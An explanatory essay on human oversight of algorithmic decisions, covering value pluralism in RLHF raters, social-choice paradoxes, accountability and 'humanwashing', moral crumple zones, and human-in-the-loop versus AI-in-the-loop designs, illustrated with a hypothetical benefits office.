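Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report the widest recent survey, from Meta, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose among answers to everyday chatbot requests. The answers reflected different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models were much more alike, leaning towards secular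 values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

This sameness affects training because raters can only choose from the answers they see. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. A developer could therefore recruit a representative group of raters and still fail to learn what many of them want.

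Where raters come from also affects what they consider unsafe. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight sets of safety ratings that reported both the raters' demographics and their country. They grouped countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight sets, a rater's zone helped predict their ratings even after accounting for the available data on age, gender and ethnicity.

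The researchers then sorted raters into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that only one group would judge unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the sets, though the share falls to about 3% if the threshold is set to require stronger evidence. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from a more traditional group considered it harmful, but none of the eight from the more secular group did. A developer who recruited only the more secular group would have labelled it safe. Language models could not reliably replace the missing raters, but they could help identify items that needed a wider range of people.

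*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found differences within Europe too when it compared language models' values with answers to the European Social Survey. The models matched Swedes' answers best and Bulgarians' worst, and the gap in fit between those countries was larger than the gap between groups within any single social factor the researchers examined.

Differences between demographic groups are less consistent. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to requests about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But in *PluriHarms* (2026), education, gender and politics predicted ratings of harm, while race and income did not. *Whose View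 of Safety?* (2025) found only small differences in how harmful people considered AI-generated images. When a woman and a man each scored the harm to themselves, the woman's score was higher 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Members of a group also disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and no group scored above 0.44. In Saakyan and colleagues' study, cultural zone accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation between raters. So adding one woman or one Bulgarian to a panel does not add "women's values" or "Bulgarian values". But it does matter whether raters belong to the group a text is about. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders tended to underestimate harm in content about Asian people, and to see more harm than insiders did in content about Black people, women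 and LGBTQ+ people.

### Why conflicting values are hard to combine

Even if every group is represented, somebody has to turn their views into one rule. Suppose the benefits office asks three groups of equal size what should happen to a payment while the reviewer checks a flagged claim.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop it | Pay in full | Pay half | Half-payments are confusing to administer |
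| 2 | Pay in full | Pay half | Stop it | Nobody should lose income on suspicion |
| 3 | Pay half | Stop it | Pay in full | The office should limit its losses but leave people something |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer stopping the payment to paying in full. Groups 1 and 2 prefer paying in full to paying half. Groups 2 and 3 prefer paying half to stopping the payment. Whichever option is chosen, two-thirds of people would therefore prefer another, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

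RLHF produces an answer anyway. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the answer depends on which pairs the raters compared. Whoever designs the questionnaire may therefore be choosing the policy. If raters compare stopping with full payment, and full payment with half payment, but never half payment with stopping, then stopping gets the highest reward. Leaving out a different pair makes a different option win. If they compare all three pairs equally often, all three options get the same reward, even though nobody in the table is indifferent.

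The method of counting can change the result even when preferences don't form a cycle. Several papers, including *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), find that standard RLHF works much like a Borda count, which scores options by their average rank. Suppose 60 raters rank stopping first, half-payment second and full payment third, and 40 rank half-payment first, full payment second and stopping third. With two points for first place and one for second, half-payment beats stopping by 140 points to 120, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer stopping to either alternative. People with different views of voting may see this as a good compromise or as a defeat for the majority.

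The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. Except in the simplest cases, no procedure for combining people's rankings meets all of his conditions, which include respecting unanimous preferences, not letting one person dictate the result, and comparing any two options only by how people rank those two (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats this as a warning for AI developers, not as a direct proof that they must fail. That seems right, because the theorem rules out a perfect method, but some imperfect methods are still better than others.

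### Majorities, deliberation, several models and rights

Majority rule is the simplest method, but it discards information. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, keeping every rating in one case and only the majority's verdict in the other. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more. Even a developer who cares only about toxicity therefore has a reason to keep minority ratings, but the finding doesn't establish that the result was fairer.

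Summaries of public opinion can lose minority views in the same way. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected around 15,000 criteria that members of the public had written or rated for judging AI answers. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asked for relevant Islamic context and another for no religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The condensed version keeps up to four compatible and highly rated criteria, and it contains neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

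Deliberation lets people change their minds before their preferences are counted. In the three-group example, the cycle exists only because group 1 ranks half-payment last. If the office convinced group 1 that half-payments were easy to administer, and the group moved them to second place, half-payment would beat both alternatives two to one. No group would have to change its first choice. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) was an early attempt to put public input into a model's written principles. OpenAI's survey collected individual judgments, and the company acknowledges that people need more context and time to deliberate about trade-offs between principles.

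Another option is to allow for more than one set of values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that present all the reasonable views on a subject ("Overton pluralism") and models that users or developers can steer towards the values of a particular group ("steerable pluralism"). *PLURAL* (2026) tested a model tuned to people's values in three countries. Evaluators preferred it to the ordinary version 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan, but the 58% in Brazil could have been due to chance.

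Giving each group its own model works better for advice than for decisions about who gets what. Two people can happily use chatbots with different views on grief, but a claimant has good reason to complain if they lose money because the office assigned them a stricter model than someone with an identical file. Each model would still have to combine the views of the people in its group.

A different approach is to use rights, which rule out some outcomes regardless of the numbers. In one request in the CoVal study, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Most participants' criteria opposed helping, but anti-discrimination law would forbid the hiring policy even if every rater had approved of it. In the benefits office, a rule against stopping payments before claimants have had a chance to reply would protect the 200 honest claimants at any threshold. However, rights leave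 many choices open, and people disagree about what rights require.

### When law and professional standards supply the values

In many settings a legislature or a profession has already settled what counts as a good decision, so the need to combine strangers' preferences is easy to exaggerate. For example, the court attorneys who check default judgments apply written legal requirements, and it would be wrong to replace these with a survey of people's preferences.

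Professions sometimes supply the threshold. Dominitz and Manski cite a guideline from the American Society of Clinical Oncology that recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. By the formula above, that threshold implies that failing to offer the drugs to a woman who would develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as giving them to one who would not. The society may not have reasoned this way, but doctors can look up the number, argue about it and ask the society to change it. A patient can also refuse the drugs, whereas a claimant cannot refuse to have a payment suspended.

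Benefits law defines an improper claim, so the reviewer does not have to invent a standard for each file, but it may not specify how sure the office must be before it stops a payment. The usual standard of proof in civil cases, "more likely than not", corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. But courts apply it after both sides have given evidence, whereas the system calculates its score before the claimant has said anything. If the legislature or the office set a higher threshold in the rules for suspending payments, a reviewer who cleared the 450 less certain claims would be following policy instead of defying it.

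## Whose AI is it, and who gains from having a human in the loop?

The benefits office can raise its threshold only if it controls that setting. If it licenses the system from a provider, the provider may decide how to calculate the scores, and the contract may limit what the office and its reviewer can inspect or change.

### Who owns the system and who answers for it

"Whose AI is it?" can mean at least five things, and each may have a different answer.

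| Question | A plausible answer in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Who owns the system? | The provider, which licenses it to the office |
| Who sets its purpose? | Ministers who want less fraud, and managers who chose to look for overpayments |
| Who profits? | The provider, from its fees, and the office, from the payments it stops and the staff it no longer needs |
| Who can switch it off? | The managers, or the provider if it withdraws the service |
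| Who answers for harm? | The office, if a claimant appeals; the reviewer, if managers want someone to discipline; the provider, as far as its contract and the law require |

The reviewer, who decides all 500 flagged claims, appears only in the last row.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits four barriers to holding anyone accountable for computer systems, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. Many people build each system, so nobody seems responsible for the whole. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable. People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Software companies own their products but use terms of service to deny responsibility for them. Law and professional practice have since made progress, but the barriers remain. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law journal article, likewise finds that contractual limits on liability distance AI companies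 from the harm their products cause and make injured people less likely to recover damages.

Some of the control may lie even further away, with the developers of the underlying model. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue that the pursuit of autonomous, human-level AI concentrates money and decisions in a small group of engineers. Their example is GPT-3, an early large language model in which Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in a single year, or nearly $7 million for each of OpenAI's about 150 employees. An office that builds on such a model can write its own instructions for it, but has little say over what the model has learned.

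### How a reviewer can make a flawed system acceptable

Green argues that because reviewers miss so many mistakes, oversight policies both make flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. The court was concerned about errors, bias and due process, but it let judges use the scores in sentencing if they kept their discretion and received a list of the concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and the court's concerns apply to any that do. This criticism is a little unfair, since a score could properly affect some sentences without having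 affected Loomis's. But Green is right that the court had little evidence that a judge's discretion would solve the problems it identified.

Having a reviewer also lets an organisation describe the same system in two ways. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When the public raised concerns, the service called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

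In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of the three companies that had produced the system all blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had chosen to use such a system in a largely Black city, despite its known problems with Black faces.

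Some developers seem to blame human error before anything has gone wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, by Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, draws partly on ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022. In these consultations, developers repeatedly said that a given problem would be human error and not a fault in their technology, and that they were therefore not responsible for it. The same developers often placed a lot of hope in human oversight.

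Green also argues that these policies would make leaders and vendors less accountable even if the reviewers were reliable. This is less convincing, because a reviewer who caught nearly every false flag would leave leaders and vendors with much less harm to answer for, and the managers who appointed that reviewer would deserve some credit.

### Avoiding the rules on "solely" automated decisions

Adding a human reviewer can also change which rules apply, because laws such as Article 22 of the GDPR cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green points out that people already make the final decision in most high-stakes government uses of algorithms, so these laws do not cover many of the systems that cause public outcry. The laws may also encourage organisations to add a person who does very little.

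Quick approvals would save the benefits office staff time. If its reviewer spent ten seconds approving each of the 500 flagged files, the job would take less than an hour and a half. At 20 minutes per file, it would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, says that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections merely by setting up review departments, without seriously considering whether to use the technology. His example is content moderation on social networks, where the AI decides which posts look suspicious, and which of those to remove at once, before a moderator sees anything. Moderators then follow strict instructions under pressure to work faster. Clyde says they have responsibility without power, and that executives should be accountable instead.

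Clyde overstates how wide the loophole is. European guidelines reject fabricated human involvement, and in the SCHUFA case the court did not treat the lender's formal role as decisive. But a claimant who hears that "an officer decided" may see no reason to complain, so nominal review can go unnoticed.

Other laws can create the same incentive. Wilson and colleagues, the critics of the loop metaphor, cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to say they had a human in the loop without explaining what the person did. The EU has since withdrawn the proposal.

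### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language that presents an AI system in the best possible light and omits its possible downsides. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Promising a human in the loop can be humanwashing because it sounds reassuring but commits the company to almost nothing. One typical definition requires only human input "at some level".

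Companies have some reason to expect that promising a human in the loop will reassure people. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Martin and Waldman, who found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A human could therefore make a decision seem more legitimate even if their explanation was wrong. But the source of the data had a much larger effect than who made the decision, so adding a reviewer may not reassure people very much.

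Wilson and colleagues consider a claim of human oversight likely to be humanwashing when the person has no evident effect on decisions. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, though a reviewer could be effective in an office that had never measured their effect. Wilson and colleagues do not count how many claims are empty, so they cannot show how common humanwashing is.

### The moral crumple zone

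Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. As the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains, Uber had installed its own experimental driving system in a modified Volvo. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over if necessary. Chiodo and colleagues use the NTSB's findings to reconstruct the last few seconds:

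| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator was looking down |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else |
| 1.5 | The system first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | The system gave the operator its first warning |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator began to steer. At that speed, a car covers about 3.5 metres in 0.2 seconds, so the warning was useless.

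Uber had made several decisions that left the operator as the main safeguard. It had not programmed the system to recognise pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber disabled it whenever its software was driving. Uber also expected operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The operator had been doing this for 19 minutes with no other task.

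Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the operator. The NTSB later concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

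Chiodo and colleagues say that criminal and civil liability fell on the operator and that the law did not hold the company accountable at all. This is too strong, since Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*). The operator was partly at fault, because she was streaming a television show and an attentive driver might have braked in time. But Uber had designed a job in which one person's lapse of attention could be fatal, and the operator faced the heavier legal consequences.

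Safety rules can also direct blame towards the operator. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the certification rules treat this as the pilot's failure, not a fault in the handover. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed over control. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. At one point the angle was so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot did lower the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

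Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

Time to investigate does not always lead to a fairer result. After the USS John McCain collision, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly $500 million to a modified version of the same navigation system. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two 737 Max crashes, but investigators found a design flaw and evidence that Boeing had misled the regulator. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

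### Three kinds of human involvement

If operators often have less control than people assume, a precise definition of control would help. Chiodo and colleagues define it using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question and continue with the answer. In their model the oracle is the human, who may be wrong.

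They call a question a "real query" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. A question is not a real query if the program ignores the answer or reaches the same result whatever the person says. The person can also stop the program, but this does not count as changing its result.

| Kind of involvement | Real queries | Example: planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
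| Endpoint action | One, at the very end | The driver chooses from several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The driver and the program work out the timing, type of route and stops together |

Let *x* be the case being handled and *f* the function that gives the human's answers. In trivial monitoring, the machine calculates the result, *h(x)*, alone, and there is no result if the person stops it. In endpoint action, the machine turns the case into a question, *g(x)*, and the person's answer, *f(g(x))*, is the result. In involved interaction, the person's answer to one question can determine the machine's next step and next question.

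Endpoint action could in theory replace a fixed list of questions. Instead of answering 20 yes-or-no questions, a driver could choose from a list of every possible combination of answers. The two methods are equivalent for a computer, but not for a person, who would have to choose from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

This model does not match Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch. If a gate can only approve the machine's answer or abort the process, its role is what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. The model is harder to apply to the benefits office, where the payment continues if the reviewer rejects a flag. One could call the review an endpoint action, because the claimant gets a different result, or trivial monitoring, because the process simply stopped.

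A person who has the power to change a result may not use it. Chiodo and colleagues say that the lender in the SCHUFA case appeared to have an endpoint role but reverted to trivial monitoring by relying so heavily on the score. They suggest that more questions during the process, such as whether an applicant's postcode should affect the score, could have prevented this. This might help, but a hurried employee can give routine answers to those questions too.

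### Explaining the result and assigning responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large "black box" becomes several smaller ones. But this also makes it harder to tell which answer or calculation caused a mistake. They conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and assigning legal responsibility for it.

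Suppose the benefits system prompts the reviewer to judge whether a gap in an address history is suspicious and whether a tax record is more reliable than the claimant's form. The reviewer wrongly answers yes to both, and either answer is enough to stop the payment. The reasons for the decision are clear from the log. But if the office reruns the case and corrects only one answer, the payment still stops, so neither mistake seems to have made the difference. If two people had answered one question each, each could blame the other for the stopped payment.

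This shows how the trade-off can arise, but not that it always does. The mathematical model does not define responsibility or explanation, so the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable rests on an informal argument. In many cases, rerunning the system with one answer changed would show which step was decisive.

A simple process can also make responsibility look clearer than it is. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral as a failure of endpoint action. The alarm system displayed the word "fire" without giving the exact location. The employee on duty, who was working unsupervised on his third day, sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. It is easy to identify what these two people did, but other people had designed the alarm and left a new employee alone with it. Chiodo and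 colleagues therefore do not want courts to treat the human in the loop as a scapegoat, and suggest judges could divide liability among several parties.

### What claimants and deployers can gain

A reviewer can be useful to claimants even if the deployer appointed one mainly to protect itself. Crootof and colleagues argue that people need to know the reasons for a decision before they can tell their side of the story. A claimant can ask a named reviewer for those reasons and present new evidence. The reviewer may invent a justification afterwards, but a claimant can challenge a bad reason more easily than an unexplained score. The reviewer must be able to change the decision for any of this to work. Green adds that a right to request human review puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may not know the right exists.

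Deployers also have reasons to want mistakes caught. After its MiDAS system wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud, Michigan eventually reversed 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million. An organisation that expects refunds, lawsuits and bad publicity may prefer to pay for proper review.

This incentive is stronger when more people appeal. Suppose proper review costs the benefits office €20 per file, or €10,000 for all 500, and each appeal costs it €500. If the reviewer would catch all 200 false flags, the review pays for itself if at least 10% of the wrongly flagged claimants would otherwise appeal, because 20 appeals cost €10,000. If the reviewer would catch only half, the threshold rises to 20%. When fewer people appeal, nominal review is cheaper for the office, which also keeps the money it wrongly withheld from claimants who don't appeal. Making appeals easier would therefore help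 claimants directly and give the office a stronger reason to review files properly.

### How to tell real review from nominal review

Wilson and colleagues would ask who is involved, where they are in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. For the benefits office, useful evidence might include the following:

| Evidence | Real review | Nominal review |
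|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the reviewer's answer is changed | The payment decision changes too | The payment stops either way |
| Independent checks of the same flags before and after review | Far fewer are wrong afterwards | About as many are wrong |
| The reviewer's screen | It shows the claim, the reason for the flag and the claimant's reply | It shows a score and an "approve" button |
| Time records and staff appraisals | Hard files take longer, and nobody is penalised for clearing claims | Every file takes seconds, and clearing claims counts against the reviewer |
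| Records of repeated mistakes | Managers change or suspend the system | The same mistakes continue |
| Contracts and disciplinary records | Managers and the provider also answer for failures | Only the reviewer does |

The independent checks are the most direct evidence. If experts examined 100 flagged claims, they would expect about 40 of the flags to be wrong. If 38 of those wrong flags survived review, the reviewer would be making almost no difference, but if only ten survived, the reviewer would be correcting most of them. The experts would also have to count improper claims that the reviewer had wrongly cleared.

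Testing whether the reviewer's answers affect the system requires access to the system. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a machine could prompt a person for many answers and then not use them, and nobody could detect this by watching the person work. If the provider's contract prevents such tests, the office cannot be sure that its reviewer has any effect.

Contracts and disciplinary records show who is held responsible for errors, which is a separate question from how well reviewers catch them. A reviewer could catch most of the false flags and still be the only person punished for the ones that got through.

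## What changes if the AI is put in the human's loop instead?

In human review, a person usually responds to output the system has already produced. Some computer scientists would instead have people run the process and make the decisions, with the AI assisting them, an arrangement often called "AI in the loop". If this worked, it would answer two of the critics' complaints: that designers fit people to the machine after building it, and that the machine acts unless someone stops it.

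### Separate scales for automation and control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was an early advocate of putting AI in the human's loop. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he called for "a second Copernican Revolution" that would put people at the centre of design in place of algorithms. He argued that designers should build tools that people control instead of trying to imitate people. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he objects that "human in the loop" often implies a "grudging acceptance" of human control. He proposes the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop", where the group means the colleagues and managers people normally work with. Wallach, Flohr and colleagues, in *Exercises in Human-Centered AI*, describe the proposal as putting AI in the loop around humans.

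Shneiderman thought engineers had been using the wrong scale. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank listed ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The benefits office would be at level 5 if the system could stop a payment only after the reviewer approved it, and at level 7 if the system stopped the payment and then informed the reviewer. On this list, every increase in automation reduces human control.

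A draft that Shneiderman (2020) circulated that February, under the same main title, uses two scales.

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| High automation | Airbags, pacemakers | Digital cameras, lifts |
| Low automation | Mousetraps, land mines | Bicycles, pianos |

A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, but the user chooses what to photograph. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person's face on the screen to change the focus.

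Shneiderman also compares four ways to relieve pain after surgery. A drip that delivers a fixed amount of medicine is low in both human control and automation. A machine that chose doses using body sensors would be more automated, but sensors can't measure how much pain a patient feels. If the patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent an overdose, human control is high and automation is low. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to adjust the doses, and has a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of devices. The patient still decides when to ask for relief, so the extra automation need not reduce human control.

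Shneiderman accepts that human control should sometimes be limited. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it. People also make fatal mistakes, so designers build in limits. For example, pilots can engage reverse thrust only after a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a chapter that uses the framework, likewise says the right combination of human control and automation depends on context, such as how quickly a system must act and how much people need to learn from the work.

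The framework's main gap is that it lacks objective measures of control and automation, which Shneiderman says researchers still need. Without them, the benefits office could claim to be high on both scales, because its system scores 10,000 claims and its reviewer can overturn any flag. But a claim of high human control means little unless it specifies what the person controls, and this reviewer cannot change the threshold or open an unflagged file.

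### "Humans in charge" at Stanford

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) held a conference on this reversal on 15 November 2022. Stanford HAI's *2022 HAI Fall Conference on AI in the Loop* (2022) told participants that people are in charge and that AI belongs "in-the-loop". In Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022), the co-host Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering, said that human control should be the default and that people should use autonomous AI "only rarely under special circumstances". He added that a company's wish for profit was not reason enough to depart from this. His position is stricter than Shneiderman's, which allows computers to take over any task that people understand well and can standardise, such as changing gear in a car.

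Several speakers thought developers were measuring the wrong things. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) reports that Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research wanted developers to ask what people can do with a model, as well as what the model can do. According to the summary of the talk, developers of programming assistants look at how often programmers accept a suggestion. This leaves out the time programmers spend writing prompts and checking and editing the code. In the benefits office, a high approval rate could hide similar extra work.

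Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University described a casino that had replaced its bartenders with machines. The cocktail servers complained that the machines were slow, that the drinks were poor and that their tips had fallen. Testing the machines alone might not have revealed the drop in tips.

### Who decides, where bias enters and what counts as success

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) turned the slogan into a more precise distinction. They use "human in the loop" more narrowly than it is used in policy, for systems in which the AI drives the decision and people guide or correct it. When a person is in control, they call the system AI in the loop, and they think researchers often mislabel such systems as human in the loop.

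Their example of a human in the loop is a user of a video recommendation system, who might helpfully report an inappropriate video or maliciously promote one. In both cases, the system processes the feedback and selects what to show.

Their example of AI in the loop is a physician who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a painful knee injury. The AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may answer that relieving the patient's acute pain matters more. Or the patient may never have mentioned the diabetes, in which case the physician changes the prescription.

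In both examples a person and an AI exchange information. Without the AI, the physician would still treat patients, though perhaps less well, but the video service would have no recommendations. This test reverses Baum and Laux's, which removes the person instead. The physician's AI also comments on a decision that a person has already made, so it takes the corrective position that policy usually gives to the human.

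| | Human in the loop (narrow sense) | AI in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The AI, with some help from people | A person, with information and options from the AI |
| Where bias enters | Past data, and the knowledge or advice people supply | Past data and the model, and the person's interpretation of the output |
| How to measure success | Scores for the AI, such as accuracy | Results of the whole process, such as patients' health, and considerations such as fairness |

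The middle row shows why human control may not remove bias. Developers of an AI that takes advice from people have to work out whose advice is credible, while a person who takes advice from an AI may trust it only if it confirms what they already believe. Similarly, in the European hiring experiment, recruiters' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend measuring success with ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component at a time and see how the results change. For the physician, this could mean comparing patients' health with and without the AI's warnings. Measuring only the accuracy of the warnings would not be enough, because the physician might ignore correct warnings and follow mistaken ones.

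Natarajan and colleagues add that the two arrangements are usually nested, with narrow tasks that an AI can lead sitting inside broader decisions that people should lead. Checking whether two drugs interact is a well-defined task, so an AI can lead it and people can correct it. Medical diagnosis as a whole is much less well defined, so a physician should lead it, and can use the automated drug check along the way.

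Natarajan and colleagues put fraud detection on the automated side. They describe AI flagging suspicious transactions and people confirming them, which is more or less what the benefits office does now, so their paper doesn't support abolishing the flags. But the office also has to decide whether a family should lose its income. That decision may depend on why there is a gap in someone's address history, and putting the AI in the human's loop has more to offer there. The paper is conceptual and does not test whether either arrangement works better.

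### Human in the lead

In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) proposes a rule for choosing which tasks people should lead. Li applies *metis*, a Greek word for practical knowledge gained through experience, to tasks that people do entirely on computers but that depend on relationships, institutions and disputed values. Unlike filtering spam, planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer is such a task if the patient's family disagrees about how aggressive it should be. More data could reduce uncertainty about the tumour without settling what the family would consider a good outcome.

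Li looks for five characteristics:

- the consequences are impossible to undo;
- the difficulty lies in relationships between people, such as building trust;
- the rules are vague or contested;
- other people keep adapting their behaviour to get round the system;
- a particular person must answer for the result.

If a task scores high on at least three, Li recommends a "human in the lead", who does the task while AI provides analysis and drafts. For well-defined tasks with occasional unusual cases, Li would keep the human in the loop to review what the AI has done. Like Relins and Birks, Li thinks properly reviewing the harder tasks means redoing the work, and adds that the system has by then presented it as finished.

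Li calls the leading person's involvement "constitutive", but defines the word more strictly than Baum and Laux do. An employee who must approve every file, and does so without reading them, meets Baum and Laux's definition but is only supervising by Li's standard.

The rule's result depends on how one describes the task, much as it did with the lift whose passengers may or may not be "in the loop". Li lists only two main characteristics for fraud detection, adversaries and irreversible consequences, and a human lead requires three. But if the task is described as "deciding whether to stop a benefit payment", an official must also answer for the decision, which adds the third.

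Some of the characteristics also justify only a smaller human role than leading. Li's example of accountability is a simple tax return, which is easy to compute but which a person must sign under penalty of perjury. This justifies requiring a signature, and perhaps a careful reading, but not making the person do the sums. Li argues that the need for human leadership is permanent because it comes from human institutions and not from the limits of current AI. Li supports this with social theory and examples, but does not compare the results of human-led and AI-led work.

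### The benefits office in reverse

If the benefits office adopted AI in the loop in full, its work might change like this:

| | The system flags and a person reviews | A person investigates and the AI assists |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The system scores every claim, and the reviewer reads the 500 it flags | A caseworker reads a claim, asks the claimant about anything odd and forms a view, then uses the AI to check it against the records |
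| If nobody acts | The file waits or the payment stops, depending on the set-up | The payment continues |
| Measures | The share of flags that are correct, and files cleared per day | Wrongful stops, overpayments and underpayments found, waiting times, and how staff do with and without the AI |
| If the office uses no AI | No files reach the reviewer | Caseworkers carry on, perhaps more slowly |

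*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) describes an existing government system whose developers chose an AI-in-the-loop design because planning decisions have legal and social consequences. The planner remains the primary actor, and the AI assists.

In the full version, the benefits office's caseworkers would read all 10,000 claims. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 3,333 hours, compared with 167 hours for the 500 flagged claims. If the caseworkers had time for only 500 claims and picked them at random, they could expect to find 20 improper ones, because 4% of all claims are improper, while the 500 that the system flags include 300 improper ones.

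Nesting would avoid most of this loss. The AI could still suggest where to look, but a caseworker would have to hear from the claimant and record some evidence before stopping a payment. The office would have to accept that some improper payments would continue in the meantime.

Asking the person to judge first would not guarantee independent judgment either. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice still abandoned many correct answers after seeing it. A caseworker who forms a view first might do the same, especially if a manager would later ask why they had disagreed with the system.

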